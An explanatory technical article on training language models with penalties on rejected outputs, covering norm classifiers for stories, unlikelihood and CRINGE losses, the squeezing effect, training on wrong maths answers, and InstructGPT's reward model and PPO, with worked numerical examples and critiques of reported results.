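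The researchers also tried the method on toxicity and sentiment datasets. On a balanced toxicity set, the toxic share fell from 33% to 29%. This relative fall of 12% is well below the range in the abstract, and the difference would be only about one standard error even with 300 samples from each model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that the method reduces toxic language, although they support its use on some kinds of story.

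As training makes the model's non-normative sentences rarer, a growing share of the sentences penalized are normative ones that the classifier rejected by mistake. Suppose the classifier is right 81% of the time on both normative and non-normative sentences. When 58% of the model's sentences are non-normative, about 15% of the rejected ones are actually normative. When the non-normative share has dropped to 23%, that figure is 44%. At 90% accuracy, the share of mistaken rejections would still rise from 7% to 27%.

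Peng and colleagues also measured perplexity, a sensible check because their loss has no KL penalty. (The mean word loss of 3.0 in the worked example corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.) But perplexity on these corpora is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to avoid theft and forgery should be worse at predicting stories that contain them, even if it writes as fluently as before.

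Low perplexity can also be misleading. One model that Tambwekar and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 5.7, compared with 48 for the starting model. But it reached one of the chosen events, a character coming to admire another, in only 16% of stories, while the starting model did so in 36%.

### Sentences without context and norms from one culture

The norm classifier reads one sentence at a time, so it must give "He laughed" the same label after a joke, where it is harmless, as after an accident, where it is cruel. Frazier et al. and Peng et al. both acknowledge this limitation. Because of it, a model can write a story whose events are unacceptable as a whole even though each sentence is acceptable. The classifier also can't distinguish a story that condones a theft from one in which the thief is caught and apologises.

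This is a serious restriction for fiction. *Plotto* is based on the theory that stories come from conflict, and its conflicts often involve somebody behaving badly. A model that never described bad behaviour would hardly help the writers the book was meant for. The measure in the table counts every sentence describing bad behaviour as a failure, whatever its role in the plot.

The norms come mostly from the United States. The comic is American, and so were the crowd workers who labelled the *Plotto* and science fiction test sets. *Goofus & Gallant* is also about children, so it covers matters like sharing toys much more than matters like confidentiality at work. Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on stories from other cultures, but few stories label their characters' conduct as clearly as the comic does. A classifier can also be biased against particular groups within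 one culture. Frazier and colleagues also warn that someone could swap the labels and use the classifier to train a model to behave badly.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) uses the same classifier to shape the behaviour of agents in text-based environments. The paper describes Gallant as an exemplary child in Western society at the time the comics were created. Reusing the classifier avoids collecting new demonstrations for every task, but it applies the norms of that time and place to settings that the comic never showed.

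A single label also does not show which norm a sentence breaks. Goofus's rudeness and his cruelty both count as non-normative, so the loss treats them alike. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds a second task, in which a classifier identifies the social principle that an action follows or violates. With these labels, a developer could penalise cruelty in a story without penalising bad table manners.

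## Penalising the tokens of rejected replies with the CRINGE loss

When a whole reply is labelled as rejected, training can also apply a separate loss to each of its tokens, which falls as that token becomes less likely. This pushes the tokens' probability down, whereas the loss printed in the 2020 paper on GPT-2 could make rejected sentences more likely. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot with such a penalty, called CRINGE ("ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration"), had a classifier label the chatbot's new replies, and trained it again. The classifier accepted 99.9% of its replies to toxic messages, up from 59.4%.

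### Unlikelihood training

An earlier penalty of this kind came from research on repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had a standard language model continue Wikipedia articles, always taking its most probable word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The researchers proposed the loss $-\log(1-p)$ from the first section, summed over a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens at position $t$:

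$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose one unwanted token has probability $p$. The derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)$. Their product is $p$, so training pushes the logit down with strength $p$. It pushes up the logit of any other token, with probability $q$, with strength $pq/(1-p)$. These upward pushes add up to $p$, and the most likely tokens get the largest shares.

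In the three-word example, "yes" starts with a probability of 0.20, "no" with 0.50 and "idiot" with 0.30. One step of size 1 lowers "idiot" to 0.21. Nearly all of the freed probability goes to "no", which rises to 0.58, while "yes" gains less than 0.01.

A simple rule can find a repeated phrase and the exact tokens in it, so Welleck and colleagues didn't need a classifier. They trained the standard model for 1,500 more updates, about half with this penalty and half with the ordinary loss. The share of repeated text fell to about 14%, and perplexity hardly changed.

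A penalty on a whole rejected reply also falls on its harmless words, and one of Welleck and colleagues' side experiments suggests that this could do damage. They penalised randomly chosen tokens in the model's own continuations. Penalising 10% of the tokens cut repetition from 43% to 25%, but penalising 90% left it at 43% and halved the number of different words the model used. With beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate texts at once, even the 90% penalty reduced repetition. Nobody had judged those continuations to be bad, so the test was harsher than penalising only rejected replies.

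### How the CRINGE loss differs

The CRINGE loss compares the rejected token with an alternative. At each position in a rejected reply, the training program takes the model's most probable tokens other than the rejected one (five of them in the experiments) and draws one at random according to their probabilities. If $s^-$ is the logit of the rejected token and $s^+$ the logit of the drawn one, the loss is

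$$L_{\text{CR}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it compares two tokens instead of two replies. If the rejected token has probability $p^-$ and the drawn token has probability $p^+$, the gradient pushes the rejected token's logit down by $p^-/(p^- + p^+)$, pushes the drawn token's logit up by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged.

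The table gives both losses for one set of logits, with "idiot" as the rejected word. CRINGE samples "no" about 71% of the time and "yes" about 29%.

| Word | Logit | Probability | Push from unlikelihood | Push from CRINGE if it draws "no" | Push from CRINGE if it draws "yes" | Average push from CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.17 |
| no | 0.92 | 0.50 | +0.21 | +0.38 | 0 | +0.27 |
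| idiot | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| *Loss* | | | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The two losses can differ much more with a real vocabulary. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.01 and the drawn one 0.02, unlikelihood pushes the rejected token down with strength 0.01 and CRINGE with strength 0.33. If the drawn token has a probability of 0.90, both push with a strength of about 0.01. CRINGE pushes strongly whenever the rejected token is not much less likely than the drawn one, even if both have low probabilities because the model has spread its probability over many tokens.

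The drawn token isn't guaranteed to be a good one, and Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can already suggest reasonable alternatives. After a hostile message, the most likely alternative to one insult may be another insult, which the loss would then promote. Ordinary training on good replies helps to prevent this. The full loss is $L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{CR}}$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on accepted replies and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning and the penalty are therefore applied at the same time rather than in sequence.

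### Training on the chatbot's own replies

In the first round, Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot on existing datasets of acceptable and unacceptable text. The chatbot then wrote new replies to the prompts in its training data, and a classifier labelled each one. The researchers added these replies to the data and trained the chatbot again.

The classifier affects the loss only from the second round on. Its mistakes then matter more than they would if the loss only penalised rejected replies, because the replies it accepts become demonstrations. If it misses a veiled insult, the cross-entropy loss makes the model more likely to produce that insult.

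### Steering the output without retraining

Adolphs and colleagues compared CRINGE with methods that use a classifier while the chatbot is writing. A reranker uses best-of-N sampling, which doesn't help if all the replies are bad. FUDGE and PACER apply a classifier at every token. *DIRECTOR* (2022) gives the rule behind this kind of steering:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{acceptable}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, P(\text{acceptable} \mid x_{1:t})$$

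Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a 0.95 probability of being acceptable, "no" 0.90 and "idiot" 0.05. Multiplying the language model's probabilities for these words by the classifier's, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.30 to 0.02 without changing the language model's weights.

FUDGE is slow because its separate classifier evaluates every candidate token at every step. Director is faster because it adds a classifier to the language model as a second output layer. Developers train both layers, and the model combines their scores as it generates text. However, Director changes the model's architecture, while CRINGE changes only the loss.

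### Results on toxic messages and contradictions

The first two tests used a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, pretrained on Reddit discussions. People online often answer one toxic comment with another, and the model had learned to do the same. The safety test used toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts and measured the share of replies that a classifier accepted.

The researchers also measured F1, the word overlap between the chatbot's replies and human ones, on ordinary conversations. A chatbot that gave the same bland answer to everything would have a low F1. In a separate test, they trained the chatbot on examples that people had labelled as contradictory or consistent, then measured how often it avoided contradicting what it had said earlier in a conversation.

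| Method | Safe replies | F1 in the safety test | Replies without contradictions | F1 in the contradiction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 | 88.0% | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 | 91.5% | 17.7 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
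| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

The three methods with a separate classifier did worse on safety than any method that trained the chatbot on bad examples. They also lowered F1 in both tests, while unlikelihood and CRINGE kept it steady or raised it slightly.

After one round, CRINGE did no better on safety than Director, so its lead comes from the second round. The comparison doesn't include a second round for unlikelihood or Director, which might also have improved with one.

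The classifier that labelled replies for the second round of safety training also scored the safety test, so the 99.9% could partly reflect that classifier's errors. Adolphs and colleagues repeated the test with Perspective, a separate toxicity-scoring service. It accepted 77.2% of the original chatbot's replies, 93.8% after unlikelihood training, 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after two. The second round still improves safety on this test, but the total gain is about 23 percentage points instead of about 40. Director scored 100.0%, so CRINGE no longer outperforms it.

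Accepted replies weren't always good. The CRINGE chatbot responded to one obscene message with sympathy, asked whether the user had any pets and mentioned having a cat. Neither measure would catch this, because the classifier detects only toxicity and F1 is measured on ordinary conversations.

The third test had the broader aim of learning from people's positive and negative ratings of a chatbot's replies in about 22,000 conversations. It used a larger BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters and a search engine. The second round of CRINGE raised F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on topics that had appeared in training. On new topics, F1 fell from 18.4 to 17.8, below the 18.5 for unlikelihood, and perplexity rose from 9.6 to 11.6. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be the reason. A classifier trained on the same ratings would probably also be less reliable on new topics, and the second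 round can't correct for that because it reuses the original prompts.

### The squeezing effect

Penalising one token can also take probability from acceptable ones. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They analysed supervised fine-tuning in reverse, which is equivalent to giving the rejected token a weight of −1. The downward push on the rejected token's logit is $1-p$, which is strongest when the token is already rare, as the second section showed. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's probability.

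Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.70, "yes" 0.299 and "idiot" 0.001. One step of size 1 against "idiot" raises "no" to 0.78 and lowers "yes" to 0.22, although nobody rejected "yes". The probability of "idiot" could fall by at most 0.001, so nearly all of the increase for "no" came from "yes".

Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, this update always lowers the probability of the rejected label and raises that of the most likely other label. The remaining labels tend to lose probability if they were already unlikely, and more of them do when the distribution is already peaked. The proof leaves out the upward push from a preferred reply, which can cancel part of the effect.

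They then looked for the effect in DPO, which pushes down one reply in each pair, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, the preferred replies and paraphrases of them became less likely (the likelihood displacement described earlier), while the model grew more confident in its first choices. The summed log-probabilities of the model's top token at each position of the preferred reply rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training, the fault that unlikelihood training was meant to fix.

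Their remedy was to include the rejected replies in supervised fine-tuning, so that they were no longer rare when DPO began. Before DPO, a ChatGPT judge preferred the resulting model to the standard one in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, the ChatGPT judge preferred it in 69% of comparisons and a Claude judge in 60%. The remedy suits datasets in which the rejected reply is merely the weaker of two decent answers, but with toxic replies it would first train the model to produce insults.

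Unlikelihood and CRINGE avoid the worst of the problem because they push a rejected token down less as it becomes unlikely. The table compares the downward push on a rejected token at three probabilities, assuming for CRINGE that the drawn token has half of the remaining probability. The last row gives the average push, $p(1-p)$, in reinforcement learning that penalises the model's own rejected samples.

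| Penalty | Token at 0.001 | Token at 0.30 | Token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in reverse | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| CRINGE | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The last column matters when a label covers a whole reply. A token with a probability of 0.99 is usually the end of a word or something that grammar requires, and is seldom the reason for the rejection. Unlikelihood and CRINGE penalise such tokens hardest and rely on the accepted replies to restore their probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before the weights change, which makes a more selective penalty possible.

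### Training on wrong answers alone

CRINGE combines its penalty with training on good replies. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a model can improve from a penalty alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, and the researchers trained the model only on the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other copies on only the correct answers, or on both kinds with PPO or GRPO.

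They scored each model by the share of problems it solved in one try and the share it solved in at least one of 256 tries. AIME 2025 is a competition for strong school students.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
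| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

With a single try, training on wrong answers came within a point of the best method on MATH. With 256 tries, it did better than the other three methods on both tests, though AIME has only 30 problems and it beat GRPO there by one. Training on correct answers concentrates probability on the solutions the model found, which helps the first try but makes later tries less varied. Penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability over the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them.

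The method therefore depends on the model having good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by penalising wrong answers with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. It reached 94.0% on MATH in one try, close to the 94.5% that the same model achieves with the mode on. The penalty seems to have brought out an ability that the model already had. A chatbot would gain less if penalising one insult mainly made other insults more likely.

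Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. Performance declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding the correct answers at a tenth of the weight avoided the decline, and the model solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one try and 96.7% within 256 tries.

Rejected replies may have their main effect on prompts unlike those in the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into a part that makes preferred replies more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. The part for rejected replies had no clear effect on which replies the model moved towards when prompts were like the training data, but it did affect this on unfamiliar prompts later in training.

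### Plausible wrong answers

The choice of wrong answers matters too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems that were well argued but had the wrong final answer. They gave it a high reward when the answer was wrong, the format was correct, and both a reward model and a grader rated the reasoning highly. They then used DPO on pairs of these solutions and correct ones, rather than training on wrong answers alone. The models they trained with DPO had already been through reinforcement learning.

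| Average score on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong answers | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible wrong answers worked better than ordinary ones for all three models. Their gain over reinforcement learning alone was at most 0.55 points, which could be noise. The abstract reports a 2.03% improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but for Qwen2.5-7B that number matches the gap to a weaker model that had received extra fine-tuning on wrong solutions. The stronger result is that ordinary wrong answers lowered the average for every model, by almost four points for the smallest.

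Most of the ordinary wrong answers contained obvious logical errors, while the plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. The squeezing effect is one possible explanation for the difference. If a model rarely makes obvious errors, penalising them takes probability from other answers, including good ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise traces squeezing to rejected replies that are too easy to tell apart from good ones. But Di and colleagues measured plausibility with a reward model, not with the trained models' own probabilities for each answer, so their results don't show whether the ordinary wrong answers did harm because the models were unlikely to produce them.

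## InstructGPT and reward models trained on rankings

The classifiers in the earlier cases labelled one text at a time. InstructGPT, which OpenAI developed from GPT-3, used a reward model trained on people's rankings of several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service that gives other developers access to its models. They are now of historical interest, but they made it standard to fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then train it against a learned model that scores its responses.

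Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe versions of InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The models on the API were trained slightly differently, so the results below are for the research versions.

### Three datasets

The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank responses. The prompts came from these contractors and from customers who had tried an earlier model on OpenAI's website.

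| Dataset | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A response to each prompt |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The cross-entropy loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but people's ratings of the responses kept rising. The loss measures how well a model predicts one contractor's wording, so it was a poor guide to which model people would prefer.

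The contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the results.

### From a ranking to a classifier of pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

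The reward model's loss for one pair, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It converts two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This makes the reward model a classifier whose input is a pair of responses and whose label is the one that people chose. For one prompt, InstructGPT's loss is the average over all the pairs in the ranking:

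$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and a contractor ranks four responses from best to worst:

- A: "Rinse it in cold water, then rub in some washing-up liquid."
- B: "Try cold water."
- C: "Buy a new shirt."
- D: "Learn to hold a cup, idiot."

Partway through training, the reward model scores them 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0. It has A and B in the wrong order.

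| Pair | Score gap | Probability of the contractor's choice | Loss | Push on the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The average loss is 0.40. Each pair pushes the better response's score up and the worse one's down by one minus the probability in the third column. With these pushes averaged over the six pairs, a step of size 1 taken directly on the scores raises A by 0.20 and lowers B by 0.04, C by 0.06 and D by 0.10. The loss falls to 0.35, and B's lead over A shrinks from 0.5 to 0.26. A pair in the wrong order, like A and B here, gives a larger gradient than a pair with similar scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states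 that pairs with similar scores give the largest.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Each response appears in up to eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same response up to eight times. Putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same update stopped the overfitting. It also saved computing time, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

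The final reward model had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy. In a test of generalisation across people, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the remaining error may come from differences of opinion that no single score could capture.

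### The score in the training objective

Adding 5 to every score would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because only the gaps count. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. They then trained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

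The first part is the reward with a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta = 0.02$. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, is ordinary next-token training on text $z$ from the pretraining data. In the paper, "InstructGPT" usually means a model trained with both parts.

Suppose the finished reward model gives response A a score of 1.5, and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write it. The penalty is 0.02 × log 20, or 0.06, so the reward is 1.44. For the penalty to reach 1, the policy would have to become $e^{50}$ times as likely as the SFT model to write the response. This can happen in a long response because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 200-token response, each token would only have to become about 1.28 times as likely.

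### PPO's clipped update

The baseline that PPO subtracts from each reward comes from a separate network, the value model, which predicts the reward. The difference is called the advantage. If the prediction for the coffee prompt is 0.40, response A has an advantage of about 1.04. (PPO computes an advantage for every token, but the principle is the same.)

Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch, and let $\hat{A}$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

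$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any value of $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest limit. With InstructGPT's $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If "idiot" had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote response D, its negative advantage pushes that probability down until it reaches 0.24. Below that, the objective stops improving, so this sample has no further effect. A token from response A that started at 0.30 is likewise pushed up only to 0.36. If updates from other samples have instead raised "idiot" to 0.40, the clipping doesn't apply and the full downward push remains.

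Clipping is based on how much the policy has changed since it generated the batch, while the KL penalty is based on how much it has changed from the SFT model. InstructGPT's run had about 500 batches of 512 responses each, so many small steps permitted by clipping could add up to a large change from the SFT model.

### What people thought of the results

The contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Contractors who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

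SFT achieved a large part of this gain. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. Versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of older language tasks, beat the same SFT model in 29.8% and 26.8%. Plain GPT-3 got lower quality ratings than either of them, so the SFT model would probably beat it in more than 70% of comparisons, about as often as InstructGPT beat the SFT model.

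This is only a rough way to divide the credit, since two models' win rates against a third don't exactly predict how they compare with each other. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the results against the SFT model, predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the contractors preferred it in 78% of direct comparisons. SFT also took much less computation. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for the largest InstructGPT and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

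The results on toxic text were much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue sentences from the web and scored the continuations with Perspective, the toxicity service also used in the CRINGE tests. The table gives the average scores for the largest models. Lower scores mean less toxic text.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
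| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and the small improvement from SFT had disappeared. When told to write offensive text, InstructGPT complied far more readily than GPT-3. This fits the order of priorities in the training data, since a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness will favour responses that follow instructions, including instructions to be abusive.

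The SFT model's low toxicity is not a clear success either. Human raters also found it the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least and rated them worst at following on from the original sentences. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or degenerate text.

In tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

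### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, a cost that the researchers call the alignment tax. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
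| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Scores on three of the four tests had already fallen after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the decline. However, the SFT column doesn't show the exact starting point for PPO, because the PPO runs started from other fine-tuned models. Those models were trained for only two passes through the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in.

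Continuing next-token training on pretraining text during PPO recovered most of what the models had lost. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those from PPO alone. But without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score was still 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

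A stronger KL penalty was less effective. In tests on the smallest model, even a $\beta$ of 2, which is 100 times the usual value, did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly limit how the policy handles a passage from SQuAD. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

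### Using rankings without reinforcement learning

Two methods from 2023 avoid the heavy computation of PPO by using the rankings directly in a loss computed from the language model's probabilities. Both penalise the model when it assigns a higher probability to a worse response than to a better one.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, first collect several responses to each prompt. These can come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and a reward model or human labels supply the ranking. The language model's own score for a response is its average log-probability per token, $p_i$. The loss is

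$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*$ is the response with the highest reward. The first sum is the ranking loss, and the second is the SFT loss on the best response.

In the coffee example, suppose the average log-probabilities for A, B, C and D are −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.1. Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order: B is ahead of A by 0.3, D is ahead of A by 0.1, and D is ahead of C by 0.4. The ranking loss is the sum of these gaps, 0.8. It pushes A and C up and B and D down, and the three pairs already in the right order add nothing to it. Once the whole ranking is right, only the SFT term remains. The SFT term also counteracts likelihood displacement, because it always pushes up the probability of the best response.

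Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, using prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. RRHF raised the average reward from −1.18 to between −1.03 and −0.96, depending on how they sampled the responses, while PPO reached −1.03. In 100 human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied the rest. The researchers took their PPO settings from work on a different model, so better tuning might have improved PPO's results.

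RRHF worked less well on a model that had not been through SFT. When applied to LLaMA, the base model that was fine-tuned to make Alpaca, RRHF raised the reward from −1.89 to −1.34, but it also raised the perplexity of the model's responses under GPT-2 from 21 to 67. For Alpaca, perplexity barely changed.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use one better response $y^+$ and one worse response $y^-$ at a time, and require a margin $\delta$ between them:

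$$L = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The last term is an SFT loss on a reference response, weighted by $\lambda$. It keeps the policy near the SFT model without a second copy in memory.

Unlike RRHF, this loss uses the total log-probability of each response, so it depends on response length. If A has 15 tokens and D has 8, their totals in the example are −18.0 and −8.8. With a margin of 1, the first term is 10.2, even though D's average per token is only 0.1 higher. Length is less of a problem when the two responses are similarly long, as summaries of the same post often are.

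Zhao and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for other models. They tried using the comparisons directly, and also trained a ranking model on them and had it rank new summaries from the SFT model. The table shows how often the ranking model preferred each system's summary to a human-written one.

| Training of the 770-million-parameter model | Win rate |
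|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0% |
| More SFT on the summaries that people preferred | 51.7% |
| More SFT on the best of eight new summaries | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the human comparisons | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on ranked new summaries | 86.2% |

Training on rejected summaries made a large difference, since the additional SFT runs used only the preferred ones. The ranking model also helped choose some of the training data, so its rankings were not an independent evaluation, but people's choices agreed with them. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, people chose the SLiC-HF summary for 73% of the posts, the human-written one for 13%, and the SFT and continued SFT summaries for 5% each.

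People also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. When SLiC-HF used a reward model instead of a ranking model, the figure was 56%, which was not a statistically significant preference. SLiC-HF's summaries were slightly longer, and after adjusting for length the two systems were about equal. The T5 model was much smaller than the PPO model, but it relied on a ranking model with 11 billion parameters.

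### What open recipes have kept

Recent open recipes usually still begin with SFT, but use far more data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the first two stages, with 2.1 million examples for SFT, about 165 times the number of demonstration prompts InstructGPT had, and 150,000 pairs of responses for preference tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that one branch of the Olmo 3 family skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

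The learned reward model now has a smaller role than in InstructGPT. Much reinforcement learning now uses mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe with no reward model. All of its prompts have checkable answers, and its developers wanted to avoid reward model noise that could dominate the gradient. NVIDIA kept RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), but placed it after the training on checkable tasks, to improve the overall quality of interactions.

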